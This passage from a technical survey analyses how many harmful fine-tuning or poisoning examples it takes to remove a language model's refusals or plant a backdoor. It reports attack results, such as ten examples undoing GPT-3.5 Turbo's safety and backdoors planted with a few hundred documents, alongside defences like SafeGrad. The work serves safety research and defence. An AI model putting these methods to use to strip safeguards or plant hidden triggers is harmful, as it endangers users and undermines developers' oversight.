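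If fine-tuning breaks the routing, a model should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally after much longer fine-tuning, and restoring its refusals should take far less data than teaching them did. If fine-tuning erases the recognition itself, both predictions should fail. The curvature theory predicts that doubling a short training time multiplies the damage by 16 for data unrelated to safety, but by only 4 for openly harmful data.

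Qi and colleagues' run with 100 harmful examples allows a rough check of the second figure. Attack success rose by 20.9 percentage points in two steps and by 74.9 points in four, a ratio of about 3.6. That is close to 4, but attack success is not the theory's measure of damage, and it cannot exceed 100%. Testing the fourth power would require measuring the KL divergence on safety prompts at every step of a run on harmless data.

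## Whether more safety data raises the number needed

Developers train refusals on thousands of examples or more, and ten examples can undo much of the result. Whether adding more safety data helps depends largely on whether the model trains on that data alongside the opposing examples or only before them.

### Training together and training in turn

In joint training, a model learns from safety data and opposing data in the same round. In later fine-tuning, it learns only from the opposing data, and the safety data affects the result only through the starting weights.

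A toy model shows how different the two cases are. Suppose a model treats all harmful prompts alike, so that training adjusts a single number, its log-odds of complying. If it trains on $s$ refusals and $h$ compliant responses together until the supervised loss is as low as possible, it complies with probability

$$\frac{h}{s+h}$$

Making it comply half the time therefore takes as many compliant examples as there are refusals.

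Now suppose that safety training comes first, on $s$ refusals and one compliant response that slipped in. The model then complies with probability $1/(s+1)$, so its log-odds are $-\ln s$. If each later example can raise the log-odds by at most 1, these are the numbers of compliant examples needed to reach even odds:

| Refusals in safety training | Joint training | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
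| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14 |

With ten times as much safety data, overturning the behavior takes ten times as many opposing examples in joint training, but only about two more examples in later fine-tuning. The upper bounds of Nika and colleagues grow with the number of earlier preference pairs, but they are for joint training, so they don't apply when someone fine-tunes a finished model on new data alone.

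Even in joint training, safety data protects a model only if it conflicts with the opposing data. If every compliant example contains a phrase that never appears in the refusals, a model can fit both sets by complying only when the phrase appears.

### The elasticity theorem

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining because pretraining uses much more data than alignment does. They call this tendency elasticity.

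Their theory treats training as data compression. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so lowering the loss is the same as shortening the code. The theory represents each dataset as a tree. Every response is a path of zeros and ones through the tree, and each branch is weighted by the share of responses that follow it. A model can learn the tree only down to a certain depth, which increases with the model's size. When it trains on several datasets, it learns the average of their trees, weighted by dataset size.

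The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, such as the pretraining data, a much smaller one $D_2$, such as the safety data, and a still smaller disturbance $D_3$. If $\Delta L_1$ and $\Delta L_2$ are the changes that the disturbance causes in the average loss on the first two, then, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{|\Delta L_2|}{|\Delta L_1|} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million tokens of safety data, the ratio is 100,000. If the constant is 1, a disturbance that changes the pretraining loss by 0.00001 per token changes the safety loss by 1, enough to cut the probability of a typical token in the safety data by almost two thirds. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and stretches the weaker one further.

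The proof assumes that the branch weights in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution and that the datasets are independent. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. Independence is also doubtful, since refusals and harmful answers are responses to the same requests.

The ratio doesn't need the Pareto assumption, however. A model trained jointly on $D_1$ and $D_2$ minimizes their total loss, and near a minimum a very small disturbance leaves the total almost unchanged:

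$$|D_1|\,\Delta L_1 + |D_2|\,\Delta L_2 \approx 0$$

The two changes are therefore inversely proportional to the dataset sizes but must have opposite signs, so if the model fits the safety data worse, it fits the pretraining data slightly better. Ji and colleagues conclude that it fits both worse, which cannot be right for a small enough disturbance. Their proof omits a term of the same order as its result.

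Which dataset the model comes to fit worse depends on the disturbance. Harmful examples that resemble pretraining text and contradict refusals would worsen the fit to the safety data, as Ji and colleagues expect. The theorem assumes a disturbance independent of both datasets, which would slightly improve that fit by diluting the pretraining data.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect more safety data to help. In Ji and colleagues' formulas, the change in the safety loss is proportional to $|D_3|/|D_1|$, and the size of the safety dataset cancels out as long as it is much smaller than the pretraining data. Doubling the safety dataset would halve the ratio of the change in safety loss to the change in pretraining loss, but only by doubling the latter. The spring comparison shows which of two datasets has the larger change in loss under one disturbance, but it doesn't show that a larger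 safety dataset would have a smaller change.

The biggest problem is that the theorem describes one model trained on all three datasets together. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model trains on $D_3$ alone, so the loss includes neither the pretraining data nor the safety data. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how many examples harmful fine-tuning needs.

### Experiments with training in turn

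Unlike the theorem, Ji and colleagues' experiments involved training in stages, so they are better evidence about harmful fine-tuning. To test what they call resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets, one of them made up of safe answers, and saved each model at three points. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. The first gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The earlier versions' responses may have been easier to predict, and training loss does not measure how many examples a reversal takes.

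The rebound experiments address the question more directly because they varied the amounts of both safe and unsafe data. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive data started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The higher starting point partly explains the faster fall, but it cannot explain the lower final scores. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In these experiments, more safety data did not make the behavior last longer and may have made it less durable.

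Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied the length of safety training instead. They taught base models to give safe responses and then trained them on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted.

The variety of the safety data did matter. Huang and colleagues compared four safety datasets, ranging from a fixed refusal template to responses in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when they started equally safe and even when the second stage used ordinary instruction data. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull away from safe behavior is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens in safe responses. This sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$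 if ten opening tokens are equally likely. The team could not measure this pull in a real model, so the experiments show only that the trend runs in the predicted direction.

When Huang and colleagues trained the models on safety data again, those with longer initial safety training relearned faster, although all the models started this stage at about the same safety level. Elasticity alone does not explain this difference. Extra safety training may therefore make refusals easier to restore without making them harder to remove.

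Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, found a clearer benefit from more data, but mainly against harmless fine-tuning. They used DPO to align Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with either 22,500 or 65,600 examples. Before further training, none of the four models complied with any harmful test request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on math problems, on Alpaca, or on the ten innocuous-looking examples that Qi and colleagues had written to weaken refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

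| Model | Later training | 22,500 safety examples | 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Math problems | 47% | 11% |
| | Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
| | Ten examples | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Math problems | 12% | 22% |
| | Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| | Ten examples | 48.3% | 36.6% |

With nearly three times as much safety data, harmless datasets did much less damage to Llama, but the ten examples did more. For Mistral, the extra data helped in two cases and hurt in one. The first row of the table gives 47% and 11%, but elsewhere in the paper Perin and colleagues give 33% and 15% for what appears to be the same comparison, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

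More safety data helps Llama more than the toy model would predict. The extra data could have changed which features refusals depend on, or moved the weights to a region where small changes do less harm. Perin and colleagues give roughly the second explanation for why their own defence works. Their defence strengthens the main directions of the change that safety training made to the weights.

### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

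Souly and colleagues studied joint training, with backdoor examples mixed into other data. The 250 documents that were enough to install the backdoor in their pretraining experiments made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The larger models also trained on more clean text, which could have slowed their learning of the backdoor and cancelled out any speedup from their size. To check, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, so the amount of clean text had little effect by itself.

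Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results. In these formulas, the number of backdoor examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would therefore add only about three backdoor examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

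The researchers also tested whether earlier clean data protects a model. They took three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from different points in its pretraining and trained each on the same poisoned text. All three learned the backdoor about equally fast, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. In a fine-tuning experiment, however, a small number of backdoor examples that worked at the start failed after a long stage of harmless training. Fewer examples were needed when the harmless stage was shorter. The researchers had no good explanation, but the result shows that earlier harmless data can sometimes raise the number needed.

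In GPT-3.5 Turbo, later training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor that had taken 90 or 180 examples to plant.

Follow-up work in 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely with the behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) tested hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, using 161 combinations of data and random seed. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a much harder case, a complex behavior that had to survive several later stages of training. With 50,000 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, the behavior appeared on only 0.8% of the test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Ten times as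 many documents raised this to 20.0%. These two percentages each come from a single run, but it would still be wrong to treat 250 as the number needed for any backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written for a user with a particular name by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

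Clarke and colleagues suggest that without the clean lists, training can't separate the effect of the name from that of the task, and it favors linking German to the task. The clean lists include the task without German, so training links German to the name instead. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed, however much clean data there was.

No theory yet fully explains why the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a simple classifier. When the poisoned share of its training data falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times as strong if the classifier's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if it can learn new ones. This helps explain why very small shares can work. But with a trigger of fixed strength, success in this model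 depends on the share, so ten times as much clean data would require ten times as many poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number needed barely changed.

### Planting a behavior and removing one

Ten examples can overturn refusals, while some backdoors take hundreds or thousands. This may be because a backdoor has to leave the model's behavior unchanged when the trigger is absent, and removing refusals altogether has no such requirement.

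The other training data also has a different role with a backdoor, because a model can learn the backdoor and still fit all the clean examples, none of which contains the trigger. In *SilentCall*, the harmless examples even helped to limit the behavior to prompts with the trigger. Of 36 models that acquired the backdoor from datasets with at least as many harmless examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed it on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

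When the aim is to remove refusals altogether, refusals in the same dataset contradict the harmful examples. In the toy model, the number of harmful examples needed then rises in proportion to the number of refusals. Souly and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because nearly all the data they added consisted of harmless instructions and they always used as many refusals as backdoor examples. The number of backdoor examples needed stayed nearly constant, which is strong evidence that unrelated data gives little protection. It does not show how well a large set of refusals in the same training round would protect a model. A provider that mixes safety examples into a customer's data is relying on those examples to counteract any harmful ones.

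## How the bounds compare with the measurements

The similarity between the predicted and measured numbers of examples is not evidence for the theory. In the worked examples, simple learners needed between one and a few dozen training examples, and Qi and colleagues overturned most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten. But the predicted number depends heavily on the regularization strength λ. To produce a log-odds shift of 5.9, the largest measured in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the one-feature preference model from the section on bounds needs 1 preference pair if λ is 0.01, 4 if λ is 0.1, 32 if λ is 1 and 313 if λ is 10. With λ = 0.3 it needs ten, the same number Qi and colleagues used. Ordinary fine-tuning has no λ to measure, so the formula could have matched almost any experimental result.

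### What each number establishes

The numbers also differ in that some are upper bounds and others are lower bounds. This section introduces lower bounds from two papers. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives them for particular trained classifiers, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives them for a group of language models that vote. The table compares both with results from earlier sections.

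| Work | Learner | Starting point | Target | Who chooses the data | Number | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu | Logistic regression with a penalty | Zero weights | Exact weights | Teacher who can invent any example | 36 examples (worked case) | Upper and lower |
| Liu and Zhu | The same | Zero weights | The same decisions | The same | 1 example | Upper and lower |
| Nika and colleagues | DPO with a penalty and fixed features | Reference policy | Close to one policy | Attacker with full knowledge | 34 pairs (worked case) | Upper |
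| Nika and colleagues | The same, with 100 earlier pairs | Reference policy | Close to one policy | The same | −66 pairs | Lower, but empty |
| Suya and colleagues | Support vector machine | None, trained from scratch | One exact classifier | Attacker with full knowledge | 1,667 added points | Lower |
| *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* | 20 language models that vote | Base model | Particular unsafe text | Attacker who alters alignment data | More than 9 altered examples | Lower |
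| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Aligned model | Harmful answers to most requests | Researchers | 10 demonstrations | Upper |
| Souly and colleagues | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | Untrained | Gibberish after a trigger | Researchers | 250 documents | Upper |
| Microsoft | 15 language models, by reinforcement learning | Aligned model | More permissive behavior | Researchers | 1 prompt | Upper |

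Every experimental row is an upper bound on the number of examples needed. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but nine might have been too. Failed tests could not rule that out, because nobody can try every possible example. Even a single example of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has $10^{100}$ possible versions. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed, but that result covers only documents made in one particular way.

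A teaching set constructed on paper, like a successful experiment, shows only that a given number of examples is enough. Showing that fewer would fail takes a matching lower bound, which Liu and Zhu also proved. Their bound for distant targets is proportional to the penalty weight λ, so it is zero when training has no penalty. The lower bound for DPO is also zero without a penalty, and even with one it gave no information in some common cases.

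For fine-tuning an ordinary aligned model on demonstrations, the best lower bound anyone can currently prove seems to be one example, because a model does not change without training. The minimum for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' setting was therefore between one and ten examples. For reinforcement learning, both bounds are one prompt if the change Microsoft reported counts as success, since one prompt was enough. This does not settle the minimum number of scored responses.

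### A lower bound for one particular model

Suya and colleagues studied an attacker who adds points to a clean training set $D_c$ so that training returns a chosen classifier $\theta_p$. Their lower bound follows from what it means to minimize a loss. If training returns $\theta_p$, no other classifier $\theta$ can have a lower total loss on the clean and added data together. On the clean data alone, some other classifier usually does better. The added points have to make up the difference, and each can contribute only so much. Leaving out the penalty terms, the number of added points is at least

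$$\frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)\big]}$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the clean data and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. If the original classifier beats the target by 100 on the clean data, and no single point can favor the target by more than 2, the attacker needs at least 50 points. Any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid bound, so the researchers tried every intermediate classifier that their own attack produced and kept the highest result.

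They could then compare the bound with the number of points the attack had used:

| Task for a support vector machine | Clean examples | Points the attack used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one group of low earners as high earners | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Misread about 5% of handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 |
| Confuse about 10% of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 32 | 15 |

In the first case the attack was close to the best possible. In the other two, a better attack might need only half as many points, or the bound might be too low.

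Each lower bound applies only to the exact classifier that the attack produced. Another classifier with the same error rate might take fewer points, so the table does not show that 15 points are necessary to confuse 10% of dogs and fish. Suya and colleagues also derive a bound for every classifier close to the target, but they count a classifier as close only if it has nearly the same loss as the target on every possible point, which is much stricter than having the same error rate.

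The denominator has to be at least as large as the true maximum, which was hard to find even for logistic regression. The researchers could find only an approximate maximum, which might be too small and make the bound too high, so they reported no bound for that model. A cruder bound is available if examples have limited length, because the difference in loss can't exceed the longest example's length times the distance between the two weight vectors. Using that product in the denominator gives a lower but valid bound.

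The same argument explains the gap between joint training and later fine-tuning. In the toy model from the previous section, the training data contains 10,000 refusals and the target is to comply half the time. The bound is then 10,000 compliant examples, exactly the number needed. If someone fine-tunes the finished model without those refusals, the clean dataset is empty, so the numerator is zero and so is the bound. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights would take the place of the clean data. At least $\lambda D/R$ examples of length at most $R$ would then be needed to reach a target at distance $D$, which is the limit derived earlier for a support vector machine.

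This reasoning applies to any model, simple or complex, as long as training finds the lowest total loss. Training a support vector machine does this, but fine-tuning a language model stops at a different point, which depends on where it started and how long it ran.

### Lower bounds for language models

One way around this problem is to analyze the training process itself. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a region guaranteed to contain every set of weights an attacker could produce by changing a limited number of examples. If every model in that region behaves acceptably, no such attack can succeed. The method applies in principle to any model trained with the usual gradient methods. Its guarantees are sound, but it may fail to certify a safe model.

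A simplified case shows what it would take to protect refusals. Suppose no update can move the weights by more than $c$. After $T$ updates the weights are at most $cT$ from the start, so if every compliant model were farther away than that, no dataset could remove the refusals in $T$ updates. But nobody knows the distance to the nearest compliant model. An experiment that produces a compliant model shows that one lies within the distance the weights moved, but another may be closer. So experiments give upper bounds on this distance too, and a safety guarantee needs a lower bound.

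*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* gets a guarantee by training 20 models instead of one. It divides HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, into 20 parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions. An altered example affects only the model that trained on it, so nine altered examples leave at least 11 models unaffected. With nine altered examples, the stronger of the paper's two methods certified a harmless stretch of at least 21 tokens.

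This lower bound shows that such bounds are possible for language models, but it does not carry over to harmful fine-tuning. The tests concerned particular unsafe responses, and a model could comply using different wording. The guarantee also covers only changes to the alignment data. Fine-tuning all 20 finished models on ten harmful examples would affect every vote. Ordinary aligned models do not use voting, and none of this work gives a number of fine-tuning examples below which such a model is sure to keep refusing.

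### Why the formulas don't fit a real model

The formulas for linear learners need fixed features, which a real model has only when a developer trains just its last layer. If all the weights can change, the closest equivalent is to treat the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in each weight as a feature. That gives billions of features, but the model is approximately linear in them while its weights stay near their starting values.

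In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved bounds on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, assuming squared-error loss and an explicit penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. They also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning did not behave linearly. A strong penalty keeps the approximation accurate but may prevent the model from learning its task.

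Without such a penalty, the features can change during training. Springer and colleagues argue that the directions to which safety is most sensitive rotate during fine-tuning, so an estimate of them made beforehand is accurate only very close to the aligned model. Their theorem treats this rotation as a minor correction and covers only the beginning of training, but a count of the examples needed has to cover the whole run.

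Success also depends on how the model behaves, not on reaching a particular point in weight space, and nobody knows how far away the nearest compliant model is. So even a developer with all the weights and training code could not simply measure $D$ and calculate the number of examples.

### Early stopping as a stand-in for λ

Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes over the data, and a model that takes few steps cannot move far. This raises the question of whether stopping early has the same effect as a penalty toward the starting point, and if so, for what value of λ.

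For linear regression there is a good answer. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge regression with gradient descent in very small steps, stopped at time $t$. Both move the weights part of the way from the start to the best fit. In a direction that the data determines with strength $s$, ridge regression covers a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the distance and gradient descent covers $1 - e^{-ts}$. Setting $\lambda = 1/t$ makes them similar:

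| $s \times t$ | Ridge regression | Stopped gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |

No value of $\lambda$ makes ridge regression agree with stopped gradient descent in every direction. But the expected error of stopped gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$, whatever the features.

The match between stopped and penalized training is looser for the kind of loss used in fine-tuning. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that, for every smooth convex loss, the weights from stopped training are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as those from penalized training, and the two point in directions at most 45 degrees apart. This holds with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size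 and $t$ the number of steps. The number of examples in the teaching formulas grows with the square of the distance, so if the distance is off by a factor of 3.415, the number of examples is off by a factor of almost 12.

Putting this stand-in into the formula for logistic regression has a surprising result. Wu and colleagues average the loss over examples, while Liu and Zhu add it up, so for $m$ examples and $T$ steps the equivalent λ in the teaching formula is $m/(\eta T)$. The requirement for moving the weights a distance $D$ becomes

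$$m \ge \frac{m}{\eta T} \cdot \frac{D^2}{0.2785}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \eta T \ge \frac{D^2}{0.2785}$$

The number of examples cancels out, so the bound sets only a minimum amount of training, which one example used many times can satisfy as well as many examples used once. If early stopping keeps a model near its starting point, capping the number of examples does little without also capping the number of passes.

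This minimum is also not a true lower bound. With $D = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it is 36 steps, but gradient descent on a single repeated example of length 2 covers the distance in 21. An example of length 20 covers it in one step, because the first update depends only on the slope of the loss at the start, whereas a penalized learner has to balance the penalty against the slope at the end. The one-step case violates the condition in Wu and colleagues' theorem that steps be small compared with the curvature of the loss, but the 21-step case satisfies it.

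Long training weakens the analogy further. When a linear classifier can fit all its data, which is common when features outnumber examples, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector for as long as it runs. Wu and colleagues found that under a common condition, the stopped and penalized solutions still approach each other if λ is adjusted along the way. They also constructed a two-point dataset for which the distance between the solutions grows without limit, although extremely slowly.

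These theorems assume convexity, which language models lack. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, extend early-stopping theory to networks with the attention layers that language models use. They treat fine-tuning as regression and assume networks wide enough that the features hardly change. Their result concerns how accurately a model learns from noisy data when training stops at the right time, not how little chosen data is needed to change its behavior.

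Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound how far fine-tuning can move the weights in time $t$. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the limit is proportional to $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. Without a penalty, it is proportional to $t$. At $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 10$, the limit without the penalty is about ten times as large, and it keeps growing with $t$. Early stopping therefore restrains a model only if whoever runs the training chooses to stop.

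The pull toward the start may not depend on distance. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyzes a simplified network in which each feature's coefficient is a product of trained weights. The main pull during fine-tuning depended on which coefficients pretraining had made nonzero and on their signs, but not on their sizes. If refusals worked this way, making them stronger without changing the features they rely on would add little protection, and λ times a squared distance would be the wrong formula for the pull.

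### What the theory gets right

Even if the formulas can't produce a number for a real model, they predict what should make a model easier or harder to redirect, and some of those predictions are testable. They concern the distance to the target set, the number of independent features, the pull toward the start and the attacker's knowledge of the learner.

The evidence on distance is mixed. In *Safety Offset Learning*, datasets that required a larger change did more damage when the model could not take a shortcut, but this relates the size of the change to the damage, not to the number of examples. If safety training moved models farther from compliance, more of it should make them harder to redirect, but the experiments in the previous section found no consistent benefit. Hossain and colleagues raised the harm scores of all 21 models they tested above 0.74 out of 1 while mostly preserving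 capability, so none was out of reach. Allowing a 20% loss of capability instead of 10% raised the scores further, with especially large jumps for two small Qwen models. The looser limit enlarges the target set, which can never make the best attack worse, so only the size of those jumps is informative. A proper test of the prediction would measure how many examples it takes to overturn each of several models that differ only in how firmly they refuse.

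The number of independent features has better support. Training on one mild prompt made GPT-OSS-20B more permissive in every category of harm, and training a damaged model on one refusal restored most of its safety in other categories. When the data allowed a shortcut, refusals elsewhere mostly survived. These results fit the idea that the number of examples needed depends on how much different refusals share, but no one has yet measured that overlap first and then used it to correctly predict the number.

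A stronger pull toward the starting model helps in some cases. Qi and colleagues' ten innocuous-looking examples did little damage in a short training run and a lot in a longer one, but training length hardly mattered with 100 openly harmful examples. The theory predicts this if each harmful example pushes much harder, because a pull protects a model only when something limits the push. Keeping the first few tokens of a response close to the aligned model's also greatly reduced the damage.

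Knowing the details of the model matters less to an attacker than the theory's worst case suggests. Qi and colleagues could not see GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, yet ten examples had a larger effect on it than on Llama 2, whose weights were public. The worst case assumes that an example that helps with one possible feature is useless for the others. Refusals seem to have enough in common that an attacker can redirect them without knowing exactly where the model stores them. The attacker still needs to know which data to use, but can tell harmful examples from ordinary instructions without seeing the weights.

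## Defences when the provider runs the fine-tuning

A provider that runs the fine-tuning controls the training procedure. It can add examples of its own, limit how far training moves the model, repair the model afterwards, and reject data that looks harmful. Each of these can raise the number of harmful examples an attacker needs to overturn the model's refusals.

### Mixing in safety examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried adding refusals of harmful requests to a customer's data before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested this on three of the datasets they had already used to weaken the model:

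| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| | 10 | 72.1% |
| | 50 | 26.4% |
| | 100 | 23.0% |
| 10 innocuous-looking examples | 0 | 87.3% |
| | 3 | 43.3% |
| | 5 | 40.0% |
| | 10 | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| | 250 | 21.8% |
| | 500 | 19.7% |
| | 1,000 | 22.1% |

The added refusals lowered the harmfulness rate in every case, but never to the original model's level, which was 1.8% for the first dataset. The benefit also leveled off. Going from 50 to 100 refusals lowered the rate by only 3.4 points, and for Alpaca, 1,000 refusals did no better than 250.

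In the toy model of joint training, a model trained on equal numbers of refusals and harmful examples complies half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was lower than that, but it counts only the worst responses, so it measures something different from the toy model's compliance rate.

If the toy model is roughly right, a fixed number of safety examples should protect less and less as harmful examples accumulate. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeGrad* with Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each training set contained 1,000 examples, some harmful and the rest film reviews to classify, and the defences could use 100 safety examples. A classifier then evaluated the model's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. The last column shows the researchers' own defence.

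| Harmful examples | No defence | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 150 | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 250 | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Without a defence, 50 harmful examples made about 35% of responses harmful. With 100 safety examples mixed in, it took between 200 and 250 harmful examples to reach the same level, at least four times as many. Mixing did not stop an attacker who could upload a few hundred harmful examples.

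A provider could add more refusals as uploads grow, but when Zhang and colleagues trained damaged models on increasing numbers of safety examples, performance on the customer's task began to drop noticeably while safety hardly improved. The kind of refusal may matter more than the number. *SLDR* (2026) cites work in which a small set of safety examples preserved much of a model's safety when their style matched the customer's data. A matching style may make it harder for the model to treat the two kinds of example as separate cases. Mixing in safety examples fails when the model can separate them, as in Qi and colleagues' backdoor, where 100 refusals in the training data did not prevent harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger.

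### Holding the first tokens in place

Safety training seems to act mainly on the opening of a response, so Qi and colleagues proposed a training loss that limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens, while allowing larger changes for later ones. This should interfere little with a customer's task, which rarely depends on the first few words of a refusal.

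Zhang and colleagues tested this loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a harmless dataset of questions to translate into database queries. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 15.4% of harmful requests, up from 0%. With the constraint, it answered 3.3%. Performance on the database task was 98.5% with the constraint and 99.4% without it.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens instead of token positions. It compares an aligned model with its base model on harmful questions and selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. Training then has to preserve the aligned model's confidence in those tokens.

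Researchers have since overcome defences that are limited to the first tokens. These defences are weak partly because a model can start to refuse and then comply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a code-writing model fine-tuned on harmful data still had a probability above 0.9 of opening with a refusal on 32 of 110 requests. On 22 of those 32, it started to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway.

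### Removing the conflicting part of an update

SafeGrad, the defence in the last column of the table above, works on the gradient. At every training step it computes two gradients, $g_{\text{user}}$ for the customer's data and $g_{\text{align}}$ for a small set of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would make the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety:

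$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_{\text{align}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{user}} = (-3, 4)$. The inner product is $-3$, so the formula gives $(-3,4) + 3\,(1,0) = (0, 4)$. This removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with safety and leaves the rest unchanged, so the model can still learn from it. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient to the update, which moves the model back toward safe behavior if it has already drifted.

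In Yi and colleagues' tests of SafeGrad, the share of harmful responses stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 250, and average accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Mixing raised the number of harmful examples needed by a factor of about four. The number needed against SafeGrad is unknown because harm barely increased in the tested range, and it could be just above 250 or far higher.

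The surgery removes little of the customer's gradient because the two gradients barely conflict. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which would be $-1$ if they were exactly opposed and 0 if they were perpendicular. It was 0.02 for harmless data and only $-0.16$ for entirely harmful data. At $-0.16$, the projection removes about 2.6% of the squared length of the customer's gradient. This fits the idea that refusals depend on a small number of directions, and it explains why the customer's task hardly suffers.

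SafeGrad repeats its check at every step, so it can also respond to the gradual turn toward sensitive directions that the curvature theory describes. This works only for kinds of harm that the safety examples represent, directly or through shared features.

The defence's success depended heavily on how the provider measured safety. An ordinary supervised loss rewards the model for one particular refusal, token by token. Yi and colleagues instead used the KL divergence between the aligned model's probabilities and the current model's, which compares the two on every possible next token. With ten safety examples, 4.6% of responses were harmful under the KL loss and 31.5% under the ordinary one. Using 200 examples lowered the KL figure only slightly, to 3.9%, while the ordinary loss needed at least 100 to become comparable.

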